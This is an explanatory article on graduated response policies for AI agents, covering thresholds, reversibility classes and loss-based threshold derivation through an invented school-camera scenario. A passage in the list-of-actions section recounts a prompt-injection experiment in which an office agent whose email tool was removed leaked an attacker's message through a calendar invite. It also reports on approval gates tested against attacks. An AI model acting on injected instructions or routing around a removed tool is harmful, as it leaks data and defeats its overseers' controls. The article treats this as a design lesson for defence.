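# Graduated response policies for AI agents acting on uncertain classifications

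## What a graduated response policy is

A graduated response policy is a rule for taking stronger actions when a judgment is more likely to be correct and milder ones when it is less likely. Doctors do something similar when they order a test on a vague suspicion but start a drug on a firm one. Such policies matter for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves, because an agent often has to act on a judgment that may be wrong, such as that a file is safe to delete or that an object on a video feed is a gun.

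Judgments of this kind are classifications, in which the agent assigns a case to one of a fixed set of categories. The simplest set is "threat" and "harmless". A classification is uncertain when the evidence fits more than one category. The agent can raise a false alarm by treating a harmless case as a threat, or miss a real threat by treating it as harmless. With the same detector and evidence, a designer can usually make one of these errors rarer only by accepting more of the other. An agent that does nothing has in effect treated the case as harmless, so it can still miss a threat.

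*CENTRY* (2026), which describes a method for monitoring AI systems and correcting them while they run, contains a compact example of such a policy. The system under watch retrieves information from outside sources before it answers, and the monitor estimates the probability that this data has become a risk. Up to a lower bound, the rule changes nothing. From there up to a probability of 0.90, it disables a source of doubtful origin and requires an approved one. Above 0.90 it also requires two independent approved sources to agree before the system may give a high-confidence answer. In the worked case the probability comes out at 0.977, so the rule selects the strongest step. (The 0.90 is there for illustration. Where such a number ought to come from is a question of its own.)

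Any graduated response policy has response levels and thresholds. A response level is one of the actions the agent can take, ordered from doing nothing to the most severe. A threshold is the probability at which the next stronger action becomes the better choice.

### The school camera

One invented example recurs throughout. A school has cameras at its entrances and an AI agent that watches the video. The agent sees an object in someone's hand that may be a gun, and it has four response levels:

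- **Level 0:** log it. The agent saves the image and the time and disturbs nobody.
- **Level 1:** quietly alert staff on site, who can go and look.
- **Level 2:** lock the doors.
- **Level 3:** call armed police.

The school, the agent and all the numbers given for them later are imaginary, but a real system raised a false gun alarm at a Maryland high school in 2025.

With four response levels, errors vary in severity. If the detector mistakes an umbrella for a gun, a level 1 false alarm sends a member of staff to the entrance unnecessarily, while a level 3 false alarm sends armed officers towards a child. Misses vary too. If the gun is real, alerting staff may be too little, but it is more than only saving a picture. A count of the detector's errors therefore doesn't show how the agent responded to each one, which is much of what a parent or head teacher would want to know.

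### Score, probability, severity and reversibility

Four quantities bear on the choice of level, and people often run them together.

The detector's score is the number that the software outputs for an image. It typically lies between 0 and 1, but a score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean a 90 percent chance that the image shows a gun. To find out whether nine in ten of the images that score 0.9 really show guns, someone has to check what those images show. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a control layer that decides how much scrutiny each action of a software agent should get. The layer takes a raw score for the chance that an action is a mistake and converts it into a probability, using a separate set of cases whose outcomes are known.

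A detector's score differs from the probability that the threat is real partly because of the base rate, which is how common the threat is among all the cases the system processes. A school camera records phones, umbrellas and instrument cases all day and almost never a gun, so even a detector that seldom errs on any single image has far more chances to mistake an umbrella for a gun than to detect a real one. The same image with the same score would justify a much higher probability at the door of a shooting range.

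Severity is how much harm an action does if the judgment behind it is wrong. It does not depend on the agent's confidence. If armed police confront a pupil because an agent mistook an umbrella for a gun, the harm is the same whether the agent was nearly certain or guessing. Severity also differs from the seriousness of the threat. A gun in a school is a very serious threat, but quietly messaging staff about it is a low-severity action.

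Reversibility describes who can undo an action's effects, how fully, and how quickly. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) propose a five-level scale of reversibility for software agents and treat it as separate from severity and the model's confidence. In one of their examples, an agent can delete a public message, but the people who read it may still know what it contained. In another, an agent can restore a private file from a saved copy, but doing so can erase anything a colleague has added since.

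Severe actions are often hard to reverse, but an agent choosing an action should consider severity and reversibility separately. Switching off a ventilator for five minutes is easy to reverse, in the sense that the switch goes back on, but it may kill the patient. An email asking a colleague for a second look can't be unsent, but sending it does little harm. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades what an agent did on a single severity scale that combines reversibility with how far the effect spreads and whether it gives someone new access. That seems reasonable for grading the damage after an attack, but it loses a distinction that is useful when choosing an action beforehand. Zhang and colleagues add a practical reason to keep the two separate: reversibility affects which safeguards are available. An agent can try out a reversible change in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system,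 but their scheme rules that option out for an irreversible commitment.

Some designs assess severity and reversibility separately but leave out probability. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that sorts an agent's actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they would do if wrong. The gate blocks some actions outright, lets low-risk ones through, and sends the rest to a human for approval. Neither dimension measures how likely the agent is to be right in a given case. Such a gate would treat a call to the police the same way whether the camera had caught a clear view of a rifle or a blurred view of an umbrella.

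### Why one threshold is too crude

*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) reviews software that learns treatment decisions from medical records. Zhao criticizes many studies for quantifying uncertainty without specifying how the system should respond to it, and lists five possible responses: recommend a treatment, defer, collect more information, restrict the set of available actions, or escalate to a human. Zhao thinks the right choice depends partly on reversibility, since a system can experiment more with low-stakes messages to patients than with changes of medication.

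A single threshold allows only two responses. Suppose the school's designer sets one, below which the agent only logs what it detects and above which it calls armed police. If the threshold is low, the agent will call police over umbrellas it mistakes for guns. If it is high, the agent may have fairly good reason to suspect a gun and tell nobody in the building. Moving the threshold only trades one failure for the other, because the probability that justifies asking a teacher to look is surely lower than the probability that justifies calling armed police.

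The graduated version has a threshold for each step up. Write *p* for the probability that the object is a gun, and *t*₁, *t*₂ and *t*₃ for three thresholds in rising order:

- if *p* is below *t*₁, log it;
- if *p* is at least *t*₁ but below *t*₂, alert staff;
- if *p* is at least *t*₂ but below *t*₃, lock the doors;
- if *p* is at least *t*₃, call armed police.

A yes-or-no rule is a graduated policy whose three thresholds are equal. The best graduated policy is therefore at least as good as the best yes-or-no rule, by the designer's own valuation of the outcomes. But badly set thresholds can easily make a graduated policy worse than a well-set yes-or-no rule, and every extra level has to be tested.

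A single threshold is also too crude when the same agent takes many different actions. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a read-only search, which the agent can repeat, and an irreversible transfer, each with a 20 percent chance of being a mistake. A gate based on confidence alone treats them alike. In a simulation, Zhang and colleagues compared such a gate with a rule that also weighed consequence and reversibility, giving both the same safeguards and computing budget. At least one harmful mistake occurred in 14.75 percent of task runs under the confidence-only gate and 7.02 percent under the other rule. The simulation assumes how well each safeguard works, so the result ranks the two rules under those assumptions and does not predict how either would perform in use.

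*A Deployment-Oriented Framework for Explainable AI-Assisted eBPF/XDP Mitigation at the IoT Edge* (2026) describes a controller that protects internet-connected devices from suspicious traffic. The controller takes a risk score, a separate confidence value and the device's criticality as inputs, and can choose only from responses that people have approved in advance. It can block traffic for a limited time when confidence in the suspicion is high, and later roll the block back. When the evidence is uncertain, it can notify an administrator. Blocking traffic to a critical device requires higher confidence or a human's confirmation, so the same suspicious traffic can lead to different responses on different devices.

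Middle levels do not eliminate errors. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) examined software that labels an agent's tools by what they do, so that a user's rule against a type of action can apply to them. The labels are sometimes wrong. When the software asked the user about every low-confidence label, the share of cases that could pass without review fell from 14 to 11 percent, and needless prompts rose from 4 to 7 percent. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse an unreviewed action is than a needless prompt, which the percentages do not measure. Asking the user also did not correct wrong labels that had high confidence, and no set of thresholds would have caught them, because thresholds depend only on the confidence assigned to each label.

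A middle level gives the agent something sensible to do before the matter is settled. *CENTRY* argues that its own strongest step, changing the data sources, is justified before anyone knows whether the original answer was wrong, partly because the change is reversible. A similar argument supports alerting staff at the school, which the agent can do on a suspicion far too weak to justify calling the police.

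### Where the idea comes from

The thresholds come from statistics. In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, Neyman and Pearson (1933) looked for the test that produces the fewest misses at a fixed rate of false alarms. Without hoping to know whether each hypothesis was true, they sought rules that would keep errors rare over many cases. Someone who designs an agent but will not be present when it acts is in a similar position. Their tests had two possible outcomes, accept or reject. In 1939 the mathematician Abraham Wald proposed a more general scheme that allowed any number of possible decisions and attached a weight to each way of being wrong, and graduated policies need both additions.

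The ladder of actions also has a later, less mathematical source in rules about force. In the 1980s and early 1990s, American police departments began to write force continuums, which are policies that rank types of force and usually link them to levels of resistance. The US National Institute of Justice's *The Use-of-Force Continuum* (2009) gives a five-step example: the officer's presence, spoken commands, bare hands, less-lethal weapons such as batons and pepper spray, and lethal force. *Examining Less Lethal Force Policy and the Force Continuum* (2013) documents how departments arrange the steps differently. Under the United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990), governments should equip police with as broad a range of means as possible, so that officers have options between spoken commands and firearms. Officers should also try non-violent means first, as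 far as possible.

An agent following a graduated response policy can skip levels. The principle of proportionality likewise sets a ceiling on lawful force without requiring an officer to go through every lower stage first. Teaching material from UNODC, the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime, warns that people often misread the principle as requiring each stage. Similarly, the camera agent can go straight from level 0 to level 3 if it has a clear view of a rifle.

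Police ladders differ from a graduated response policy in that they match force to what the other person is doing and take little account of how sure the officer is of having read the situation correctly. Military practice takes more account of that uncertainty. *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter in the US Army's handbook of operational law, describes escalation of force as the modern form of what soldiers used to call "graduated force measures", in which they try lesser means first when time and circumstances permit. At a checkpoint, those means include signs, loudspeakers, barricades and warning shots. They slow an approaching car and produce evidence, because the driver's response helps soldiers judge whether the driver means harm. A mild action can therefore change the probability on which the next decision depends. Level 1 at the school works in much the same way, since the member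 of staff who walks to the entrance may report back that they saw an umbrella.

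## Listing the actions and ranking them by severity and reversibility

To match actions to probabilities, a designer first needs to list the actions. The camera agent has four, but an office agent with email, files and a calendar has dozens, and the same tool can have very different effects depending on how the agent uses it. An email that serves as a reminder when sent to the agent's own user may be a leak when sent to a journalist. Each entry should therefore describe an effect on the world and have separate grades for severity and reversibility.

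Listing tools instead of effects leaves gaps. In one experiment in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, an office agent read material that contained an attacker's hidden instructions. A defense took away the agent's email tool, and the benchmark recorded no successful attacks in 55 runs. But in one of those runs, the agent had sent the attacker's message by inviting the attacker's address to a calendar event. A designer who had listed the effect "send text to an outsider" would have thought of the calendar too. A list of tools is almost useless for agents that operate a computer through its screen and mouse. According to IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, such an agent can do anything a person can do with a computer and browser.

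No list will be complete, so the agent also needs a rule for actions that nobody has ranked. The software that Waghmare and Sufi built treats any action it does not recognize as irreversible, which seems like the right default.

### Restoring and compensating

Database engineers worked on reversibility long before AI agents existed, because programs can fail halfway through a job. In *The Transaction Concept*, Gray (1981) sorted actions into three kinds. If a job fails, the system can and must undo "protected" actions, such as ordinary database updates, but it doesn't need to undo "unprotected" actions, such as work on a temporary file. "Real" actions, such as a cash dispenser paying out, cannot be undone.

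Even a database update becomes permanent once the whole job is final. Gray explains that an employer who has underpaid someone corrects the mistake with another transaction that pays the difference. He calls this a compensating transaction and compares it to an old accounting rule that bookkeepers never alter a wrong entry, but mark the error and add a correcting entry.

Restoring puts things back as they were, while compensating makes up for a mistake without undoing it. For example, a worker who was underpaid and later receives the missing wages ends up with the right amount of money, but the rent may have been due before the wages arrived.

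*Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) applies compensation to long jobs that hold up other work. It proposes splitting such a job into a sequence of short transactions so that other jobs can run between them. The database guarantees that either the whole sequence finishes or compensating transactions amend the part that did. An agent's tasks often follow this pattern, as when it books a flight, fails to find a hotel, and cancels the flight. The drawback is that other people can see and use the intermediate results before the compensation runs.

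Planning theory, a branch of AI that studies how to find sequences of actions leading to a goal, defines reversibility more strictly. As *POLAR* (2026) summarizes it, an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the initial state, though later work treats reversibility as a matter of degree. Whether an action counts as reversible depends on what the description of the state includes. Sending an email is reversible if the description covers only the contents of a mailbox, since deleting the sent message restores them, but not if it also covers what the recipient knows.

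The description should include more than the agent's own records. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates the agent's context, which software can always cut back to an earlier point, from the outside world, which software can only partly roll back. If the context were cut back to a point before a payment, the payment would still have been made, but the agent would have no record of it.

### Five classes of reversibility

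Waghmare and Sufi define their five classes by what recovery would take. In their definitions, the "principal" is the party whose existing authority the agent can use, such as the employee it works for.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside has changed | Reading a database record |
| R1, restorable | The principal can put back the exact earlier state | Editing a private file after saving a copy |
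| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches a state the principal accepts, at a limited and knowable cost | Creating a database table and later removing it |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a human, an outside process or unlimited effort; the class also includes changes to access, credentials, availability or physical state | Changing who may open a folder |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or compensate for it | Sending a confidential document to an outsider |

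Exact restoration, which R1 demands, has three requirements:

1. A full record of the earlier state exists, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
2. The principal already has the authority to write that state back without anyone else's help.
3. No outside party has seen, received or acted on the change.

An action can meet some of these requirements and fail others. Suppose an agent deletes a shared file and the only backup belongs to the IT department. The record exists, but the agent's user has to ask someone else to restore the file, so the deletion is R3. A public message that the agent posts and then deletes fails the third requirement if anyone has read it. Waghmare and Sufi put intended disclosure to outsiders in R4 because readers can't unlearn what they have read. A company that installs their software can lower the class of other actions if it documents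 a reason, but it can't lower the class of a disclosure. This rule is probably too strict for some secrets, since a leaked password that nobody has used yet becomes useless once it is changed.

A refund or a delete button can compensate for an action without restoring the original state. Waghmare and Sufi do not accept the existence of such a command as proof that an action is R2, because someone still has to show that the remaining consequences are limited. In one of their tests, they created a database table with automatic numbering and then removed it, but the database kept a harmless, empty internal table that had not been there before.

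*Task-State Governance* (2026) has only three classes (reversible, compensatable and irreversible) and counts a mistaken notification as compensatable, because the agent can send a cancellation after it. Under Waghmare and Sufi's rule, a message deliberately sent to an outsider is R4. Neither classification suits every message. A wrong meeting time is easy to correct, but a correction can't undo the distress of a patient who has read a mistaken cancer diagnosis, so the severity grade has to capture that difference.

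A designer can sometimes move an action into a more reversible class. Saving a copy first can make a file edit restorable, provided the software confirms that the copy exists before editing and returns to the stricter class if the copying fails. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* scores adding text to a file as irreversible because the drive in its test kept no old versions, and notes that the same action would be reversible on a drive that did. An action's grade therefore applies only to a particular installation. Making an action more reversible also usually lets an agent act at a lower probability, because mistakes are easier to correct.

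### How consistently the classes work

Waghmare and Sufi, with help from AI, gave draft grades to 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software. They graded 333 of the tools R0, meaning they can't change anything, and 115 of the other 203 irreversible. These grades are judgments about what the tools can do and don't measure how often agents take irreversible actions.

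Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them, mostly by approving batches of ratings that an AI had proposed. Of the 148 ratings, only 75 matched the draft, while 67 were stricter and six were more lenient. The ratings mostly matched at the extremes, for 28 of the 34 tools drafted as R0 and 30 of the 34 drafted as R4, but they matched for only one of the 31 drafted as R1.

The figures don't establish which set of grades is better, because one coauthor approving an AI's suggestions is not an independent check. But the trouble with R1 is worrying, because the policy that Waghmare and Sufi suggest lets an agent make R1 changes first and notify its user afterwards. Many of the disagreements were about who could reverse the change and whether an outsider might have seen it, which are the second and third requirements for exact restoration.

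They also tested an approval gate on 2,158 recorded runs of one AI model to see where it would have paused the agent. The gate requires approval for actions in R2 to R4. Once the agent has read any data, the gate also treats actions that could send data out as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list. For comparison, they used a simpler rule that requires approval for every action that writes but not for those that only read.

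In 29 runs, an attack succeeded and the action responsible was identifiable. The gate would have paused that action in all 29 runs, compared with 18 for the simpler rule. All 11 extra cases depend on treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak, which is reasonable because a web address can carry data out. The result is therefore better evidence for treating web visits as possible leaks than for using five classes.

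The gate did not reduce the number of approval requests either. Across 1,209 runs without an attack, it would have triggered 1,904 requests, compared with 1,895 for the simpler rule. A third rule that required approval only for high-severity actions would have triggered 1,087, but it would have paused just 9 of the 29 attacks. Because the runs were recordings, nobody could approve or refuse the requests, so the test can't show how much harm any of the rules would have prevented.

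### When undoing erases later work

In Waghmare and Sufi's file experiments, an agent edited a file, someone else sometimes edited it afterwards, and the researchers then tried to undo the agent's change. Restoring the whole saved copy recovered the original text every time, but it also erased the later edit in all eight cases that had one.

Two other, more careful methods did better. One restored the copy only if nobody had changed the file since. The other tried to remove the agent's edit and keep the rest, which worked when the later edit was in a separate paragraph. When both edits were on the same line, it stopped without changing anything. The test used only four small text files, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

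Something similar happened in Git, which stores successive versions of a project. The agent saved a version, a colleague saved another on top of it, and the command to go back one step then removed the colleague's version instead of the agent's. In a database, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had since added to it. The database then matched its original state exactly, so the recovery would have passed a test that checked only for a return to that state.

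An action may be reversible only for a limited time. An edit that is easy to undo at nine in the morning may be hard to undo by lunchtime, once other people have built on it. A useful entry on the list records how to undo the action, how long the undo will work, and what would end that period sooner. The method matters because its results can vary with the software. In the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not Safari, reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text from a plain text box. None of the three restored unsaved text from a rich editor, so closing a tab can't have the same reversibility grade in every case.

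### Grading severity

The severity scale in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, designed for office agents under attack, has seven levels:

- **L0:** no harmful effect.
- **L1:** a safeguard blocked the harmful action.
- **L2:** a reversible effect on the current user only.
- **L3:** an irreversible effect on the current user only.
- **L4:** an effect on another party or on something shared.
- **L5:** someone gains access or powers they did not have.
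- **L6:** a chain of harmful actions that become more severe.

A program assigns the level by checking first for new access, then for effects on others, and then for reversibility. This order can produce odd rankings. An attack that makes the agent delete the only copy of its user's thesis is rated L3, but one that makes it move a shared meeting by an hour is rated L4, even though anyone can move the meeting back. The scale also doesn't measure how much harm an action does, so deleting a shopping list gets the same level as deleting the thesis.

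People or models can apply such a ranking fairly consistently. Three AI models graded 188 runs without seeing the program's answers and matched them in 86 to 97 percent of cases, although half of those runs contained no harm. All three models missed every chain of harmful actions. When an agent sent information to an outsider and then deleted the evidence, they graded the sending and overlooked what the deletion added. A designer who grades actions one by one can easily make the same mistake, so the list should include dangerous sequences as separate entries.

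The UNGP Reporting Framework's *Severe Human Rights Impact*, written for companies, gives a definition closer to what a severity scale needs. It counts a human rights impact as severe because of its gravity, the number of people affected, or the difficulty of restoring them to their earlier position. The third criterion is reversibility, so the severity scale can use the other two: how badly a mistake would hurt someone and how many people it would hurt.

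IMDA describes how Dayos, a software company, considers severity and reversibility separately when deciding which IT requests an agent may handle alone. Dayos then sorts the requests into three tiers, in which severity rises as reversibility falls, so there is no obvious place for an action that is permanent but trivial, or quick to reverse but dangerous. Dayos also classes password resets and access requests as fully reversible, whereas Waghmare and Sufi put changes to access and credentials in R3. The stricter grade looks right, because if an agent resets a password for an impostor, a second reset locks the impostor out but can't make the messages they have already read private again.

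### Actions toward people

Both scales come from work on software and are poorly suited to actions that affect people. In July 2025, US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps, 50, at gunpoint in Tennessee while she was babysitting four young children, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). She spent six months in detention over bank thefts in North Dakota, and ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) reports that she is suing for $10 million. Bank records helped clear her, and police acknowledged errors in their investigation, according to Lacsina's *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*. Humans decided to arrest her, but an agent that can call the police can trigger the same kind of harm. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest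 on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years.

The authorities could release Lipps, but they could not undo her detention. No one could restore her earlier life from a record, and other people had already seen the arrest and acted on it. If she wins, the money will compensate her, but the arrest would still fit R2 poorly, because R2 depends on whether the *principal* accepts the result. The principal here would be the police, but Lipps lost the six months. For actions toward people, it makes more sense to ask whether the person harmed would accept the remedy as making up for the harm.

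*Article 7* of the EU AI Act, which applies from December 2027, requires the European Commission to consider how easily people can correct or reverse a system's outcomes when deciding whether to add a use of AI to the high-risk list. Outcomes that harm health, safety or fundamental rights do not count as easily reversible, whatever technical means of correction exist. The article covers types of use, but its rule also works for single actions, so a designer should not grade an action R1 if it could injure or detain someone.

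Harms to people differ in how reversible they are. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) describes minor injuries as able to heal, psychological harm as partly reversible but often persistent, and death as irreversible. A bruise and a death may both fall outside the category "easily reversible", so the severity grade has to distinguish them.

### Grading the school's four actions

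The grades below assume that the agent is wrong and the object is an umbrella.

| Level | Action | Severity | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Log it | Very low | R1 |
| 1 | Alert staff | Low | R2 |
| 2 | Lock the doors | Moderate | R3 |
| 3 | Call armed police | Very high | R4 |

Logging the image is restorable if the agent has permission to delete it and nobody outside the school has seen it. If the image leaks, a child's picture circulates with a label suggesting a gun, which makes the action R4.

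An alert can't be undone once staff have read it, but a second message can correct it, which takes a few minutes of somebody's time. Ranking an alert as mild assumes that staff count as part of the school rather than outsiders, and that they go and look quietly. If a teacher tackles the pupil, the action becomes severe.

Locking the doors shows the weakness of a single rating such as R3. Staff can unlock them in seconds, but by then several hundred pupils may have believed that someone was about to shoot them, and a child may have been stuck outside. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that R3 covers both recovery that needs a human and any change to access or availability. The school would do better to record that any member of staff with a key can reopen the doors at once, and that nobody can say how long the fright will last.

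The school can call the police back, and it should if someone finds that the object is an umbrella. But it doesn't command the officers, and it can't undo the harm once they have pointed weapons at a child. The severity grade for the police call has to include the small chance that an officer shoots. The scale in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* would put the alert, the locked doors and the police call all at L4, because each affects other people or something shared.

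The two grades rise together across these four levels, but a fifth action, such as emailing the image to every parent, would break that pattern. Emailing the image would be R4, the same class as calling armed police, and could ruin a pupil's reputation, but it would be far less likely to get anyone killed. It would also do little to stop a shooting, so the school can leave it out and make sure the agent has no means of doing it.

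## Setting thresholds from the costs of errors

The severity and reversibility grades put the camera agent's actions in order, but they don't fix the probability at which it should move from one to the next. For that, the designer has to put numbers on the harm. A loss table lists the cost of each action in each possible true situation. The school's table uses invented numbers, in which one unit is the cost of a single unnecessary alert to staff:

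| Level | Action | Loss if harmless | Loss if a gun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Log it | 0 | 1,000 |
| 1 | Alert staff | 1 | 200 |
| 2 | Lock the doors | 10 | 60 |
| 3 | Call armed police | 50 | 20 |

Losses in the "harmless" column rise with the level because stronger actions do more harm to a pupil who is only carrying an umbrella. If staff can partly undo an action, the column includes only the harm that remains. Losses in the "gun" column fall because stronger actions do more to limit a shooting. They don't reach zero because someone with a gun can still hurt people while the police are on their way.

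These losses correspond to the weights in Wald's scheme. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1949) interprets each weight as the loss suffered when a particular state of the world is true and the statistician makes a particular decision. Neyman (1956), replying to Ronald Fisher's attack on Wald, traced the idea back to Laplace, followed by Gauss.

### Deriving the thresholds

The expected loss of an action is its average loss over the two possibilities, weighted by how likely they are. With *p* again as the probability of a gun:

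expected loss = (1 − *p*) × loss if harmless + *p* × loss if a gun

The agent should choose the action with the lowest expected loss. At *p* = 20 percent, locking the doors has an expected loss of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 20. The expected loss is 40.8 for alerting staff, 44 for calling the police and 200 for logging, so the agent should lock the doors.

It should do so even though the object is probably not a gun. Similarly, Elkan (2001) argues in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that it can be rational for a bank to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate, because the bank would lose so much if the payment were fraudulent.

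The agent could recalculate all four expected losses for every image, but it is easier to work out the thresholds once. Compare a milder action with a stronger one. Let *H* be the extra loss from the stronger action if the case is harmless, and *G* the loss it saves if the threat is real. Stepping up adds *H* with probability 1 − *p* and saves *G* with probability *p*, so it pays when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*. Rearranging gives the threshold:

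step up when *p* > *H* / (*H* + *G*)

For the school, the three steps work out as follows:

| Step | *H* | *G* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log → alert staff | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1,000 − 200 = 800 | 1/801 = 0.12% |
| Alert staff → lock doors | 10 − 1 = 9 | 200 − 60 = 140 | 9/149 = 6.0% |
| Lock doors → armed police | 50 − 10 = 40 | 60 − 20 = 40 | 40/80 = 50% |

The agent should therefore alert staff even when the odds against a gun are almost 800 to 1, but call armed police only when a gun is at least as likely as not. The thresholds are this far apart because an alert does very little harm compared with the harm it prevents.

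The same formula appears in research on medical decisions. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the probability of disease above which a doctor should treat as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and *H* the net harm of treating a healthy one. This equals *H*/(*H* + *B*), which is the earlier formula with *B* in place of *G*. The model comes from *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980), which also includes ordering a test as a middle action. It derives one threshold between withholding treatment and testing, and another between testing and treating immediately.

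For a choice between two actions, Elkan shows that the four losses reduce to a single number, the threshold, which depends only on the ratio of *H* to *G*. Multiplying every loss by the same positive number doesn't change the threshold. Adding the same amount to both losses in a column doesn't change it either, because *H* and *G* are differences within columns. The designer therefore doesn't have to estimate how bad a school shooting is in total, only how much of the harm each response would prevent.

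Elkan recommends training a classifier on the data as they are, then using its probabilities to calculate the best decision. Elkan argues that building the costs into training by changing the mix of examples has little effect on some standard methods. Separating these steps also lets the school revise its losses without retraining the detector. The machine learning library scikit-learn includes a worked example that uses Elkan's problem to show how to adjust a classifier's threshold to fixed gains and costs.

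### Deciding without a probability

The formula needs a value of *p*, and it is difficult to get a trustworthy one from a detector. According to the University of St Andrews' MacTutor biography *Abraham Wald*, Wald's 1939 paper defined two kinds of decision rule. A Bayes rule, like the school's, minimizes the average loss given probabilities for the possible states of the world. A minimax rule minimizes the loss in the worst case and doesn't need those probabilities.

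Suppose the school applied minimax to its four actions without using any evidence from the image. The largest possible loss is 1,000 for logging, 200 for alerting staff, 60 for locking the doors and 50 for calling the police. Calling the police has the smallest maximum loss, so the agent would call them every time, even when the object is an umbrella. Wald's minimax rules can use evidence, and a good detector would make the result less absurd, but the rule would still not account for how rare guns are at school entrances, which a school should do if it knows they are rare.

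### Response levels that are never best

Some response levels should be left out because they are never the best choice. Suppose locking the doors costs 30 if the object is harmless and 150 if it is a gun, perhaps because the locks are slow and leave some pupils outside. The step from alerting to locking now has *H* = 29 and *G* = 50, so its threshold is 29/79, or 37 percent. The step from locking to calling the police has *H* = 20 and *G* = 130, so its threshold is 20/150, or 13 percent.

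The thresholds are in the wrong order. Whenever a gun is likely enough to make locking the doors better than alerting staff, calling the police is better still. Locking is therefore never the best action, and the designer should remove it and compare alerting staff directly with calling the police. For that step, *H* = 49 and *G* = 180, so the agent should call the police once the probability of a gun reaches 49/229, or about 21 percent.

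If the designer doesn't notice that the thresholds are in the wrong order, the program can choose a much worse action. If it checks the police threshold first, it will call the police at 14 percent, where the expected loss is about 46, compared with 29 for alerting staff. With a longer list of actions, the designer can remove any level whose threshold is at least as high as the next one's, recalculate, and repeat until the thresholds rise from each level to the next.

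Elkan gives a simpler test, by which an action is never needed if another action's loss is no higher whatever the truth is. The test is correct, but it would not rule out the slow locks, because locking, with losses of 30 for a harmless object and 150 for a gun, is better than alerting staff if there is a gun and better than calling the police if there isn't. But if the agent tossed a coin to choose between alerting staff and calling the police, the average loss would be 25.5 for a harmless object and 110 for a gun, both lower than for locking. A school would not choose this way, but because the average is lower in both cases, at least one of the two actions must be better than locking at any probability of a gun.

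A common middle level is to pass the case to a person. C. K. Chow analyzed this option in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970; reprinted in Agrawala, *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, 1977). Chow's machines read printed characters and could reject an unclear one, sending it for a second scan or to a person for inspection. Chow had already applied Wald's theory to such machines in 1957, assigning separate costs to different mistakes because reading a 4 as an asterisk may be less serious than reading it as a 9.

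In the 1970 paper, all errors cost the same. If a correct reading costs 0, an error costs 1 and a rejection costs *t*, the best rule is to accept the most likely reading if its probability is at least 1 − *t*, and otherwise to reject. For example, when a rejection costs a tenth as much as an error, the machine should accept a reading only if it is at least 90 percent likely to be correct. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* gives a more general rule, in which the classifier abstains when the expected cost of its best prediction exceeds the cost of abstaining.

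With only two categories, the more likely one always has a probability of at least 50 percent, so Chow concludes that rejecting is never worthwhile if it costs more than half as much as an error. Asking a person can therefore be a useless level too, if people are slow or expensive enough.

That limit of one half assumes that the two errors cost the same. Suppose instead that a false alarm costs 50, a miss costs 1,000 and correct decisions cost nothing. Applying the threshold formula to both steps shows that asking a person is the best action at some probabilities as long as it costs less than about 48. When a miss is this much worse than a false alarm, the main alternative to asking is raising the alarm on weak evidence, so asking can be worthwhile even if it costs nearly as much as a false alarm.

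### Eliciting the losses

There is no standard figure for the harm of frightening a child, but the formula needs only a ratio, and people can usually answer questions about trade-offs more easily than questions about amounts. A designer could ask the head teacher, "How many unnecessary lockdowns would you accept to have the doors locked once when there really is a gun, instead of only alerting staff?" If the answer is *N*, the threshold is 1/(*N* + 1).

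The school's table accepts about 16 unnecessary lockdowns for each one that is needed, 800 unnecessary alerts for each needed alert, and one unnecessary call to armed police for each needed call. A head teacher may well object that sending armed officers to a child with an umbrella is much worse than relying on locked doors when there is a gun. In that case the 50 in the table is too low, and it is better to find that out before installing the agent.

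Sinclair, Cook and colleagues use a similar quantity in medicine, the largest number of patients worth treating to prevent one bad event. They calculate the minimum risk that justifies treatment as 1 divided by the product of that number and the fraction of events that the treatment prevents. If a doctor and patient would accept 50 treatments per event prevented, and the treatment prevents half of the events, it is justified when the patient's risk is above 1/(50 × 0.5), or 4 percent. Evidence about the drug can establish what fraction of events it prevents, but not how many patients are worth treating to prevent one. Sinclair and colleagues note that the result depends on the values that clinicians and patients use.

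The designer also has to measure all the losses from the same starting point. Elkan criticizes the cost table that accompanies a well-known German credit dataset. In it, refusing a loan costs the bank 0 if the customer would have defaulted and 1 if the customer would have repaid. But a refusal leaves the bank with the same money either way. The 1 is profit the bank didn't make, which the table should instead show as a gain from lending to a customer who repays.

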